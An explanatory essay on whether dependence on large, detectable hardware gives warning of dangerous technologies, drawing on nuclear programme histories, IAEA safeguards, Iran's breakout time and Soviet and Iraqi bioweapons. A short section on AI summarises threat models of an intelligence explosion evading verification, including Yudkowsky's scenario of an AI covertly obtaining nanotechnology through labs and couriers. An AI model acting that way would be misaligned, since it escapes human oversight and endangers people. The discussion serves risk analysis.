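# Does the need for visible hardware limit how fast dangerous technologies emerge?

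## The claim and how warning time works

Dangerous technologies differ widely in the physical equipment they require. A state that wants an atomic bomb has to produce several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which takes special plants, machines and staff. Other weapons mostly require knowledge, along with equipment that many laboratories or offices already own. This difference suggests the general claim that a technology that depends on large and unusual hardware will arrive slowly, and that outsiders will see it coming.

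Three terms help in stating the claim exactly. A *build-up* is the assembling of the plants, machines, materials and staff that a technology needs before anyone can use it. Its *footprint* is its physical size, in floor area, power, staff and equipment. A *signature* is an outward sign that an observer can detect, such as heat, power use, purchases or construction. The claim is then a chain of six conditions, and it fails if any one of them fails:

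1. The capability needs special hardware, meaning equipment or material that the project does not already have and cannot easily buy.
2. Assembling that hardware takes a long time.
3. The assembly produces signatures.
4. Observers recognise the signatures for what they are.
5. Capability grows in step with hardware, so that a half-built project is still a long way from doing harm.
6. Others can act effectively in the time that remains.

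This chain of six conditions is weaker than it looks. If each had an independent 0.8 probability of holding, all six would hold only about 26% of the time. But they are probably not independent, because several depend on the technology's physical footprint. A large plant takes years to build, draws a lot of power and is hard to explain away, while a small workshop can be equipped quickly and looks like its neighbours. Some technologies will therefore probably give long warning and others almost none, with fewer cases in between than multiplying the probabilities implies.

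### Delay and warning

Delay is the time a build-up adds to a project, whether or not anybody is watching. Warning is what outsiders learn from the build-up, so it depends on somebody watching and understanding. Either can occur without the other, though people often confuse them. A state that digs a plant into a mountain may need ten years and still surprise its neighbours. A firm that announces a new production line and opens it two months later has hidden nothing, yet it leaves others almost no time to react.

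Policies can also slow a project, reveal it, or do both. An export ban on a special steel lengthens a project but may reveal nothing about it. A satellite can reveal the construction site without slowing the work. A licensing rule for the steel can do some of both, since the buyer has to wait and leave a record.

Arms-control specialists have treated warning as a goal in its own right. Fetter (1997) studied how inspectors could verify the abolition of nuclear weapons. He looked for techniques that would confirm the dismantling of existing arsenals and give timely warning of attempts to build new ones. He first worked out what standard of verification these techniques could reach, then asked in what political circumstances that standard would be adequate. That order makes sense because the number of months of warning needed depends on how fast other states can respond.

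Developing a dangerous technology takes time because people have to learn what to do and then make or buy what they need, and these two delays shrink at different rates. *AI and cheap weapons*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, separates weapons that are expensive mostly because of the technical expertise they require from those that are expensive mostly because of materials. By its account, free expert help would leave the maker of a biological weapon with only modest expenses, while a nuclear project would still have to pay for enrichment and large-scale manufacturing.

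A state may also do much of the slow building openly. Many plants are *dual-use*, with both peaceful and dangerous uses, and a state does not need to hide the construction of a plant that the rules permit. Once such a plant is running, the relevant measure is *breakout time*, the time the state would need to turn permitted capacity into a forbidden capability after deciding to do so. Breakout time can be far shorter than the original build-up.

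### The arithmetic

Suppose a build-up lasts L months. Observers first notice it after a fraction f of that period, at month fL, and need a further d months to work out what they have seen. They understand the project at month fL + d, and the project is ready at month L. *Warning time* is the interval between those two dates:

warning time = L − (fL + d) = (1 − f)L − d

The warning helps only if this interval is longer than the *response time*, the time others need to decide on and carry out an effective answer.

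If f = 0.5 and d = 6, observers notice the project halfway through its build-up and spend six months interpreting it. A 48-month build-up then gives 18 months of warning. A six-month build-up gives −3 months, so the project finishes three months before anyone outside understands it. The table shows variations on these two cases.

| Build-up (months) | Noticed at month | Time to interpret (months) | Understood at month | Warning time (months) |
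|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 24 | 6 | 30 | 18 |
| 48 | 12 | 6 | 18 | 30 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 | 9 | −3 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 6 | 7.5 | −1.5 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

Earlier detection adds much more warning on a long project than on a short one. Noticing the build-up a quarter of the way through instead of halfway adds a year of warning in the 48-month case and six weeks in the six-month case. Each month that analysts save on interpretation adds a month of warning in both cases. Better detection alone would give no warning in the six-month case, because observers who noticed the project on its first day would still not understand it until the day it finished.

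The condition for a useful warning can also be turned round to give a minimum length for the build-up:

L > (response time + d) / (1 − f)

With f = 0.5 and d = 6, a response that takes a year works only if the build-up lasts more than 36 months. Outsiders' warning can never be longer than the build-up itself, so anything that shortens the build-up also reduces the maximum warning they can get.

Real observers know none of these quantities while events are under way. They see a building or a purchase order and have to guess how far along the project is and whether it is a weapons project at all. An agency could shorten d by raising the alarm on weaker evidence, but it would then raise more false alarms. Governments that have reacted to several of those will probably want more proof the next time, and their slower response would offset some of the months saved in interpretation.

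The formula also uses the completion date as the date of danger, which is right only if capability grows in step with hardware. If the 48-month project adds equipment at an even rate, it has half of what it needs at month 24, when observers notice it. If its engineers find a design that same month that needs half as much equipment, the project is complete at once. The observers still need six months to interpret what they have seen, so they are six months late instead of 18 months early. In the extreme case, called a *hardware overhang*, nothing remains to be built because new software could immediately put existing hardware to much more powerful use.

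### A bomb that needs no scarce material

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a world without the hardware requirement for nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and later research showed that a bomb needs kilograms of fissile material, which is difficult and expensive to make. In a thought experiment he calls "easy nukes", Bostrom supposes that physics had turned out otherwise and that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, arranged in the right way, could set off a nuclear explosion.

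Governments in that world could try to suppress the knowledge, but they would have to close university physics departments without saying why, because explaining would reveal the secret. Some of the expelled researchers would guess it, and scientists abroad would discover it independently. Governments could try to suppress the materials instead, but civilisation depends on metal, broken glass would lie around for years, and people would hide batteries before the police came to take them. Even in the version Bostrom calls optimistic, many cities are destroyed and the survivors live under harsh surveillance without electricity or glass.

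In the formula, the build-up has shrunk to hours. Warning time is then negative unless observers notice the project almost as it begins and understand it almost at once. Bostrom calls the easy-nukes case a Type-1 vulnerability, meaning a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, with today's limited policing and a few people willing to destroy civilisation at any cost to themselves, devastation becomes extremely likely. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He argues that a general capacity to cope with such inventions would require real-time surveillance everywhere, which amounts to the near-immediate detection described above. The state would have to monitor people because there would be no plant to monitor.

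He also describes a less demanding, partial remedy, which is to create a bottleneck where none exists naturally. Governments could restrict DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers instead of letting anybody buy a synthesis machine. This would recreate some of the hardware requirement that physics imposed on making a nuclear bomb.

Figures in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, by the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), show that much of the barrier to building nuclear weapons lay in the material. A one-kilotonne explosion releases a little over 4 trillion joules, which would cost on the order of $50,000 as electricity at around 5 cents a kilowatt-hour. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first bombs, cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars. The later American B83 bomb cost about $8,000 per kilotonne, including research and testing. Energy was never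 the obstacle. The protection came from the need to build up the industry first, and the weapons themselves became cheap for a state that had already done so.

None of this shows that an easy route to mass destruction exists. Bostrom treats the question as open but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that no such invention awaits. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that technology is moving the world towards easy-nukes scenarios and warned of the dangers of relying too heavily on governance to prevent them. Another objection is that if devastation were so easy, it would have happened by accident long ago. Nielsen replies that only a tiny share of the possible arrangements of matter arise by chance, whereas someone who understands the physics can search where the dangerous ones are likely to be.

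Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium, each grain sealed in a thin layer of oxide. Its inhabitants would hardly know what fire was, and only that ignorance would protect them. Once they understood the chemistry, they could use a little oxygen and an intense spark to start a blaze that spread from grain to grain across the surface. Nielsen adds that whether such recipes exist depends on a world's circumstances as well as on physical law. What counts as "special" in the first condition of the chain also depends on circumstances. Glass and batteries leave no useful signature because everyone has them, and equipment that is rare today may be ordinary in twenty years.

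### Nanotechnology, AI and the nuclear yardstick

Early writers on nanotechnology and AI mostly compared each technology with nuclear weapons, and they tended to expect less warning of nanotechnology than of nuclear weapons. They drew a less sharp contrast between nanotechnology and AI than one version of the claim does, in which nanotechnology has to wait for factories while AI may need only a better program.

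Eric Drexler originated the idea of *atomically precise manufacturing* (APM), a proposed way to build large objects with every atom in a planned place. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he wrote that laying waste to the planet with bombs would take a great deal of unusual equipment and scarce isotopes, whereas one speck of self-copying machinery of this kind, made from common elements, could do it. The physicist Mark Gubrud, in a paper archived by the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, expected nanotechnology to produce secret and even "virtual" arsenals, presumably designs held ready for manufacture, and to leave less time for warning and decision.

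Carl Shulman (2009) compared AI with nuclear weapons in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*. In an *intelligence explosion*, software as capable as skilled humans designs its own successors, and progress becomes too fast for people to supervise. Shulman and Stuart Armstrong (2011) later wrote that nuclear weapons require rare radioactive materials, large specialised equipment and other inputs that outsiders can easily identify, while AI research needs only skilled researchers and computers. To verify an agreement, inspectors would have to monitor scientists and computers throughout the territory of every participating state. As with easy nukes, surveillance has to cover ordinary people and machines when there is no distinctive equipment to watch.

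Other states can punish a violation of a nuclear treaty after it happens. Shulman and Armstrong argued that this may not work for AI, because a state that secretly achieved an intelligence explosion might grow strong enough to withstand any later sanctions. They did allow that early AI systems might make agreements on AI easier to enforce.

The weak point in the comparison is that computers are hardware too. If dangerous AI needs enough of them in one place, the project will be visible. The idea of an intelligence explosion does not settle how many it needs. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon, Shulman and colleagues, traces the idea to I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter and would then find further improvements. The project can make those improvements on the computers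 it already has if they are in software, but if they require many more computers, the build-up may be visible. The argument that AI can emerge without a visible build-up therefore depends on the improvements being in software.

Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier compared nanotechnology with AI in the chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" (2008). He preferred that safe AI come before nanotechnology, because it could help people deal with nanotechnology, while he saw no way that nanotechnology would make safe AI easier to build. Huge nanocomputers might even make AI easier to build without making it any safer.

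In Yudkowsky's chapter, nanotechnology could also arrive quickly. He imagined a very fast AI that uses existing laboratories and courier services to obtain molecular nanotechnology, on the order of a week after it first becomes able to solve the protein folding problem (predicting the shape a protein folds into). He presented the scenario as his own invention, and no experiment supports it. If it is even roughly right, we can't use the years human engineers would need to develop nanotechnology to estimate how long an AI would take.

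## How long nuclear weapons programmes take and who noticed them

Nuclear weapons come closest to meeting all six conditions in the chain. Making the fissile material for the first bombs required plants the size of towns. Since the 1960s, though, a state has been able to make it in a building that looks like an ordinary factory, and outsiders have had a mixed record of finding such buildings.

### Why the material sets the pace

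States make two *fissile materials*, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. They produce plutonium in reactors and highly enriched uranium from natural uranium. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs, and *enrichment* raises that share. According to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history (Fehner and Gosling, 2012), uranium-235 is chemically identical to the much more common uranium-238, so chemists cannot separate the two, and nobody had a proven way of separating them in quantity when the American programme began.

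The design laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, accounted for only about 4% of the project's spending, while the two sites that made the fissile material accounted for more than four-fifths. By spring 1944 the laboratory had two bomb models and was testing them in drops from an aircraft, without fissile material inside. That was more than a year before the plants had made enough material for a real bomb. The designers trusted the uranium model so much that the Army used it on Hiroshima without a full test. The plutonium model was more troublesome and needed a full test, which took place in July 1945.

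In the 1960s the American weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from public sources. Within three years they had a credible design, but they were still far from having a bomb because they had no fissile material.

The Manhattan Project was largely a construction programme. It employed 130,000 people at its peak and had cost $2.2 billion by the end of the war, not adjusted for inflation. Fehner and Gosling compare its plant, payroll and workforce with those of the American car industry. Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, enriched uranium on a site of about ninety square miles, and Hanford, in Washington State, had three reactors for making plutonium.

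*The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), a longer official history, describes the size of the project's facilities. Planners expected about 13,000 people to live at Oak Ridge, which was the fifth largest town in Tennessee by the end of the war. One enrichment plant there filled a U-shaped building half a mile long, and its power station became the largest steam-electric plant in the world. A second plant needed so much copper for its magnets that the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to use instead.

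President Roosevelt approved uranium research in October 1939 and authorised the full project on 28 December 1942. The industrial part, from early 1943 to Hiroshima, took two and a half years. To go that fast, the builders skipped pilot plants, fixed their plant designs before the research was complete and paid for several unproven methods at once. Even so, the timetable depended on how fast they could produce fissile material. In July 1943 Los Alamos warned that a bomb would need three times as much of it as earlier estimated. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, then doubled the size of the plant that used magnets to separate uranium isotopes. The plant's first four production units did not run together until April 1944, four months late.

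Later programmes were slower. The Soviet Union took four years from Stalin's order for a crash programme in August 1945 to its first test. Britain took almost six years from its decision in 1947, and China almost ten from 1955. The political scientist Jacques Hymans calculated in 2012 that projects begun before 1970 took about seven years on average, and the few successful ones begun since then about seventeen. The 48-month build-up in the earlier calculation is therefore fairly short for a first bomb.

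The fifth condition in the chain, that a half-built project is still a long way from doing harm, also holds well for nuclear weapons programmes. A state with half the material for one bomb has no bomb, even though getting the rest would greatly increase its explosive power.

### Who noticed the Manhattan Project

Germany and Japan missed the American bomb programme. In August 1945 the British were holding ten German nuclear scientists at Farm Hall, a country house, and secretly recording their conversations. Several at first refused to believe the radio reports from Hiroshima. In Japan, a committee of physicists advising the navy had concluded in 1943 that even the United States would probably not manage to build a bomb during the war. Both countries had competent physicists who knew that a bomb might be possible, but they underestimated how much industry the Americans would commit to it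 and had few ways of finding out what was happening in Tennessee. Gosling writes that many of the project's own workers learned from the radio what they had been making.

The Soviet Union learned of the American and British work from a gap in scientific publishing and from spies, not by seeing the plants. In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who had published a discovery about fission in 1940, looked through Western journals for responses to it. He found none, and noticed that the leading American and British specialists had stopped publishing on fission. He inferred that their work had become secret and wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge a Soviet programme. Soviet agents in Britain had already passed on reports about a uranium bomb in autumn 1941, and the physicist Klaus Fuchs later supplied details from inside Los Alamos.

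Moscow therefore knew of the effort before the Army had acquired the land at Oak Ridge, so f in the earlier formula was close to zero. It learned of the effort from a gap in the scientific literature and from people with access, not from the size of the build-up.

The Allies overestimated Germany's progress towards a nuclear weapon. They feared a German bomb until an intelligence mission called Alsos examined the evidence in Europe in 1944. Gosling judges that German scientists were little nearer to a weapon at the end of the war than at the beginning. American analysts later underestimated the Soviet programme. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the next month. The United States learned of the test from radioactive dust that its aircraft collected over the Pacific.

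### From diffusion plants to centrifuges

The half-mile building at Oak Ridge housed a *gaseous diffusion* plant, which separated the isotopes by passing uranium gas through porous barriers. The *gas centrifuge*, a tube that spins the gas very fast, eventually replaced that method and needs far less space and power. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes a comparison of the two by R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear specialist at MIT. The diffusion plant employed some 12,000 people at its wartime peak, covered 44 acres and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that made enough uranium for one bomb a year. Such a plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

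The comparison is a little unfair because Oak Ridge was built to supply an arsenal. Power use per square metre better indicates what an observer could detect. A diffusion plant draws about 10,000 watts per square metre and a centrifuge plant about 160, which is close to the figure for an ordinary restaurant. A centrifuge plant does not stand out in infrared images or need its own power station. It also leaks so little gas that air sampling is practical only for someone who already knows roughly where to look.

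In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) concluded that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge of 1960s design without foreign help or export-controlled materials. He drew on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on once-secret American and British government studies. He also judged that detecting a clandestine centrifuge programme would be enormously difficult. If both conclusions are right, institutions focused on restricting technology will not be enough, and governments will have to address the reasons states want nuclear weapons.

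In *3 Questions*, an MIT News interview, Kemp said that the technical barrier disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, but that a state must still know how to run a research and development programme. Libya, and possibly Iraq, seem to have failed at that. He said that more than a dozen countries, including Italy and Sweden, had developed centrifuges independently, and that most stopped short of a weapon because they saw more advantage in good relations with other states.

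According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), Kemp called it "misguided" to believe that most countries' ability to build a bomb depends on importing the equipment. The former British diplomat Peter Jenkins found the article well researched but doubted that it would settle the question, which he said had divided American nuclear specialists since 1945.

Kemp's evidence is stronger on whether a state can build centrifuges than on how quickly. Iran received its first centrifuge drawings and components in 1987, from the network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan, but did not test a complete group of 164 machines until April 2006. Part of that delay was diplomatic, since Iran suspended its programme for a time after 2003. Even so, a state with purchased drawings needed well over a decade to master a machine that Kemp considers simple. The footprint of enrichment has shrunk much more than the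 time needed to learn it, so outsiders get less warning from a plant, but much of the delay remains.

Enrichment with lasers, which Acton discusses in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, might need even smaller plants that are harder to detect. But the method's history suggests that it will be slow to master. An American company gave up the country's own laser enrichment programme in 1999, after 27 years and more than $2 billion in spending.

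### Five secret sites and how they came to light

Public knowledge of secret nuclear sites comes from a few cases. The table lists five of the best known, with approximate starting dates.

| Site | Work began | Came to light | How | State of the project at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's enrichment programme | Early 1980s | 1991 | Defeat in war, a defector and inspections | Not yet enough material for a bomb |
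| Natanz, Iran | About 2000 | August 2002 | Announcement by an exile group | Under construction |
| Reactor near Al Kibar, Syria | About 2001 | 2007 | Photographs from inside | Nearly complete |
| Fordow, Iran | 2006 or 2007 | September 2009 | Western intelligence, then a letter from Iran | Under construction |
| Yongbyon enrichment hall, North Korea | April 2009 | November 2010 | North Korea showed it to visitors | Complete, and running by North Korea's account |

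Iraq is the most serious failure of detection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites for the United Nations system, visited Iraq's declared research centre regularly during the 1980s and found nothing wrong. Elsewhere, Iraq was enriching uranium with large magnets, the method used at the silver-wound plant at Oak Ridge. Western analysts thought the method obsolete and were not looking for it. Iraq also started a centrifuge programme in 1987, with help from several German engineers, and tested a centrifuge shortly before the war began in January 1991. The coalition had two nuclear sites on its target list when the air campaign began, and inspectors later identified more than twenty. A defector described the magnet programme after the war, and in June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying its equipment away from a military base.

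In August 2002 an Iranian exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz. American intelligence had probably been watching it already. Iran confirmed in February 2003 that it was building centrifuge plants. By then its centrifuge programme was more than 15 years old. The announcement still came early in the plant's life, almost four years before the 164-machine test.

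In the Syrian case, interpretation took a long time. American analysts had noticed a large square building near the Euphrates on satellite images but could not explain it. Its builders had hidden the outline of a reactor behind false walls and laid the cooling pipes underground. In spring 2007 Israel obtained photographs from inside, which showed a reactor much like North Korea's at Yongbyon. Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 6 September 2007. By then the work had gone on for about six years, and American officials believed the reactor was almost ready to operate. They had little confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium.

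Observers did better with Fordow, a centrifuge plant inside a mountain near Qom. American, British and French intelligence agencies followed it for some time before anyone mentioned it in public. Iran had apparently realised that they knew when it told the IAEA about the plant on 21 September 2009, and the three governments announced it four days later. Enrichment there began around the end of 2011, so the public had more than two years' warning.

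North Korea built a uranium enrichment plant at Yongbyon undetected, although American officials had suspected since at least 2002 that the country was working on enrichment. In November 2010 North Korean officials showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, a modern hall with about 2,000 centrifuges. They told him that they had started work on it in April 2009, the month they expelled international inspectors. The hall was inside an existing building at the country's most closely watched nuclear site, which satellites had photographed throughout the work. Hecker thought that the North Koreans must have developed the centrifuges somewhere else first, and outsiders had not found that place either.

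Routine inspection of declared material revealed none of the five cases. Most of the decisive information came from people with inside knowledge or from the government concerned. Satellite images were most useful once someone had a reason to study a particular building. The reactor and the large magnet plants were no easier to discover than the centrifuge halls. This counts against a simple link between physical footprint and detection, although five cases are too few to measure any link.

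The list also has a selection problem because it leaves out secrets that nobody has uncovered. Five discoveries would be a detection rate of 100% if five sites had existed but 50% if there had been ten, and nobody knows the total. A complete weapons programme can stay off such a list for years. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before President F. W. de Klerk confirmed in 1993 that they had existed, though foreign governments had suspected the country of building them. Long projects are probably over-represented too, since each additional year gives a defector or an analyst another chance to expose them.

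Dates of public disclosure also make the agencies look slower than they were. Governments that find a site often say nothing, to protect a source or to learn more, as they did with Fordow. The public record therefore omits some failures and understates some successes.

### How inspectors turn build time into a schedule

Detection depends less on luck where a state admits inspectors. The IAEA uses accounting, monitoring and inspection, together called *safeguards*, to check that a state has not diverted nuclear material. The agency bases its timetable on how much material a weapon would need and how long a state would take to turn that material into a weapon.

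*The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, gives the official definition of a *significant quantity* as the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The figures allow for losses in manufacturing, so they differ from the critical mass, which is the least material that can sustain a chain reaction.

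Conversion time is the IAEA's estimate of how long a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the rule that inspectors should be able to detect a diversion within roughly that period. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes that the state has already built the necessary workshops, practised with substitute materials and assembled every other component of the weapon, which is not true of most states.

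The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) lists the resulting timeliness goals. Inspectors aim to detect a diversion of separated plutonium or fresh highly enriched uranium within one month. The goal is three months for plutonium still in used reactor fuel, since a state would have to extract it first, and a year for low-enriched and natural uranium. The agency may accept longer intervals in a country where it has concluded that no undeclared material exists.

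The inspection schedule limits how long a diversion can go unnoticed, but it doesn't guarantee time to respond. If a state needs a month to convert its material and inspectors discover the diversion at the end of that month, the warning time is about zero. Safeguards work mainly by deterrence, because a government that expects inspectors to catch it may not try. In October 2026, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council that inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field over the previous year and that about 250,000 significant quantities were under safeguards worldwide, according to Shorouk News' *الوكالة الدولية للطاقة الذرية*.

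Counting declared material would not have exposed Iraq's hidden plants. The agency has since gained broader powers through a supplementary agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more information and more places. A change to the reporting rules also gives outsiders earlier notice of new plants. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June 2026 report on Iran, explains that the old rule normally required design information no later than 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Under the newer rule, modified Code 3.1, a state must report a plant as soon as it decides to build it. If the state complies, outsiders would have nearly the whole construction period as warning time. Iran stopped applying both the protocol and the newer rule in February 2021.

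### Iran's breakout time

Iran shows what happens to warning when most of the build-up is already complete and legal. In 2015 it agreed with six world powers to limit its centrifuges, uranium stockpile and enrichment level. American officials explained the agreement's value in terms of breakout time, which for Iran usually means the time needed to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and from 2019 Iran exceeded the limits in stages.

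| Date of estimate | Source | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 2015 agreement | US government | Two to three months |
| Under the agreement | US government | At least a year |
| Early 2021 | Secretary of State Antony Blinken | Three or four months |
| February 2023 | Colin Kahl, US Defense Department | About 12 days |
| July 2024 | Blinken | One or two weeks |
| May 2025 | US Defense Intelligence Agency | Probably less than a week |

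Estimated breakout time fell from a year to less than a week in about seven years, mostly where inspectors could see it happening. The IAEA reported the stockpile's growth every few months, so other governments had plenty of warning that breakout time was shrinking, though they would have had very little warning of a breakout itself.

By 2025, monthly checks would have been too infrequent, because Iran could have finished producing the material between two visits. But the agency far exceeded its minimum goal, and its inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily before June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. They might therefore have noticed a breakout within a day or two, leaving other governments several days to act.

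The breakout figures leave out the time needed to turn bomb material into a usable weapon. In March 2023 General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, said that Iran would need several more months for that. The Defense Intelligence Agency said in the same assessment of May 2025 that Iran was almost certainly not producing nuclear weapons. But weapon work can take place in small workshops that inspectors have no routine reason to visit. Outsiders could measure the production of bomb material well, but it had become the shortest part of the programme.

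### What inspectors can account for since June 2025

Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month. An early, leaked American intelligence assessment put the setback to Iran's programme at a few months, while the Pentagon said in July that it was closer to two years.

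In its last figures, the IAEA estimated that on 13 June 2025, just before the attacks, Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60%, a short step from weapon grade. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of that 440.9. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reported that the uranium enriched up to 60% would be enough for ten weapons, by an IAEA yardstick, if Iran enriched it further, and that the agency and Western governments believed most of it had survived.

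Inspectors have been unable to check since. Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo in September 2025 on procedures for inspectors to return. Reuters' *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock is 'long overdue', IAEA report says* (2025) reported in November that they had still not entered the bombed sites. The agency aims to check such material every month. Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November. A second American and Israeli campaign began on 28 February 2026 and stopped inspections again.

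The newest report is dated 13 November 2026, and the Iranian news site Tabnak published its text in Persian as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). It records that on 17 June 2026 the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum under which a final agreement would settle what happened to the enriched stock, including by diluting it inside Iran under IAEA supervision. Three weeks later, President Trump declared the memorandum finished.

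According to that report, Iran has given the agency information and access only at the Bushehr nuclear power plant, where inspectors worked normally in September and October. They cannot give the current size or location of the 440.9-kilogram stockpile, or of another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium. They have lost "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken record that links each container to its last measurement. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reported that the agency therefore cannot conclude that Iran has diverted nothing, but the agency has not found any diversion either.

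Inspectors also have two gaps in their knowledge of Iran's ability to enrich uranium. They have not seen its workshops for making and assembling centrifuges since February 2021, so they do not know how many centrifuges it has. Iran also declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, but the attacks prevented inspectors from visiting it as planned in June 2025. A year later, IAEA officials wrote that they did not know precisely where the plant was.

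The agency still monitors Iran's nuclear sites using commercial satellite images, in which it has identified bomb damage at Natanz and, in February 2026, regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored its most enriched uranium. Grossi said in October 2026 that there was no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the damaged plants, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*.

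That is some reassurance about large construction work. It is much less informative about the uranium, which Iran has already made and can move by truck. Iran could use it without repeating the years of enrichment that outsiders were able to watch, and the remaining enrichment might need only a centrifuge hall like the one satellites missed at Yongbyon.

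## Biological and chemical weapons made in ordinary buildings

A centrifuge hall can be hard to find, but an inspector who gets inside will recognise it. Plants for biological and chemical weapons are harder to recognise because they need the same kinds of buildings, equipment and trained staff as plants that make vaccines, animal feed and pesticides. Outsiders may know that such a plant exists, and even walk through it, without knowing what it is for. The hardware still takes time to assemble and produces signatures, but the fourth condition in the chain, that observers recognise those signatures for what they are, tends to fail.

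### A weapons programme inside a drug industry

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it but began a much larger weapons programme at about the same time. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) traces the decision partly to Soviet biologists, whose field had fallen behind and who won support for genetic engineering by stressing its military uses.

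Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that the government created in 1973 and presented as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Jonathan Tucker counted 47 facilities in the programme, besides five military ones, in *Bioweapons from Russia* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1999). His staff figures come from Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, who estimated that the whole programme employed about 70,000 people, some 40,000 of them in Biopreparat. The total is more than half the peak workforce of the Manhattan Project. These figures are one defector's estimate, but the programme would still have been very large with half as many people.

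The cover story also misled insiders. According to a Guardian obituary (2001), the Soviet defence ministry offered the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik his own laboratory in 1974, with an unlimited budget and 400 staff, supposedly for basic research. Officially it worked on vaccines and crop protection, and he understood its real purpose only after it was running. A foreign analyst with a satellite photograph had little chance of seeing through a story that could mislead the head of an institute for a time.

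The clearest outward sign of the programme was an accident in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States said in 1980 that it suspected a weapons plant, but some Western scientists found the meat explanation plausible, and the argument lasted into the 1990s.

Pasechnik defected to Britain in October 1989, more than 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the treaty. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed an effort ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. The two governments confronted Moscow privately in 1990. Their experts visited several sites in January 1991, but their hosts still denied having an offensive programme. Alibek defected in 1992 and supplied more detail. That April, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged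 the programme and ordered it to end.

Outsiders still know much less about the military side of the programme. As Zilinskas points out, the defectors and memoirists came from the civilian side and lacked the clearance to know about decisions at the top. The official documents remain secret, the military institutes are still closed to foreigners, and later Russian officials have again described the programme as purely defensive.

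### Iraq's import records

Iraq's programme was far smaller, but UN inspectors first visited its main plant, Al Hakam, almost four years before they could prove what it was. The plant supposedly made protein for animal feed. The first visit was in 1991, by the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council had created to disarm Iraq after that year's war. As late as 1994, one inspection team reported that the site was unsuitable for making biological weapons. According to a chronology from CBW Events, which tracks chemical and biological weapons issues, the report infuriated other inspectors.

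Trade records settled the matter. In a report to the Security Council (United Nations, 1995), the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) said that monitors inside Iraq should concentrate on techniques the country had mastered, and those watching its trade on what it would have to import. According to FAS, UNSCOM tried in autumn 1994 to account for all the equipment and growth media Iraq had acquired. Growth media are nutrients for microbes, and hospitals use them in diagnosis. In December UNSCOM asked a handful of governments for sales records, and JTA, a Jewish news agency, reported that Israel supplied documents on the sale of ten tons of growth media.

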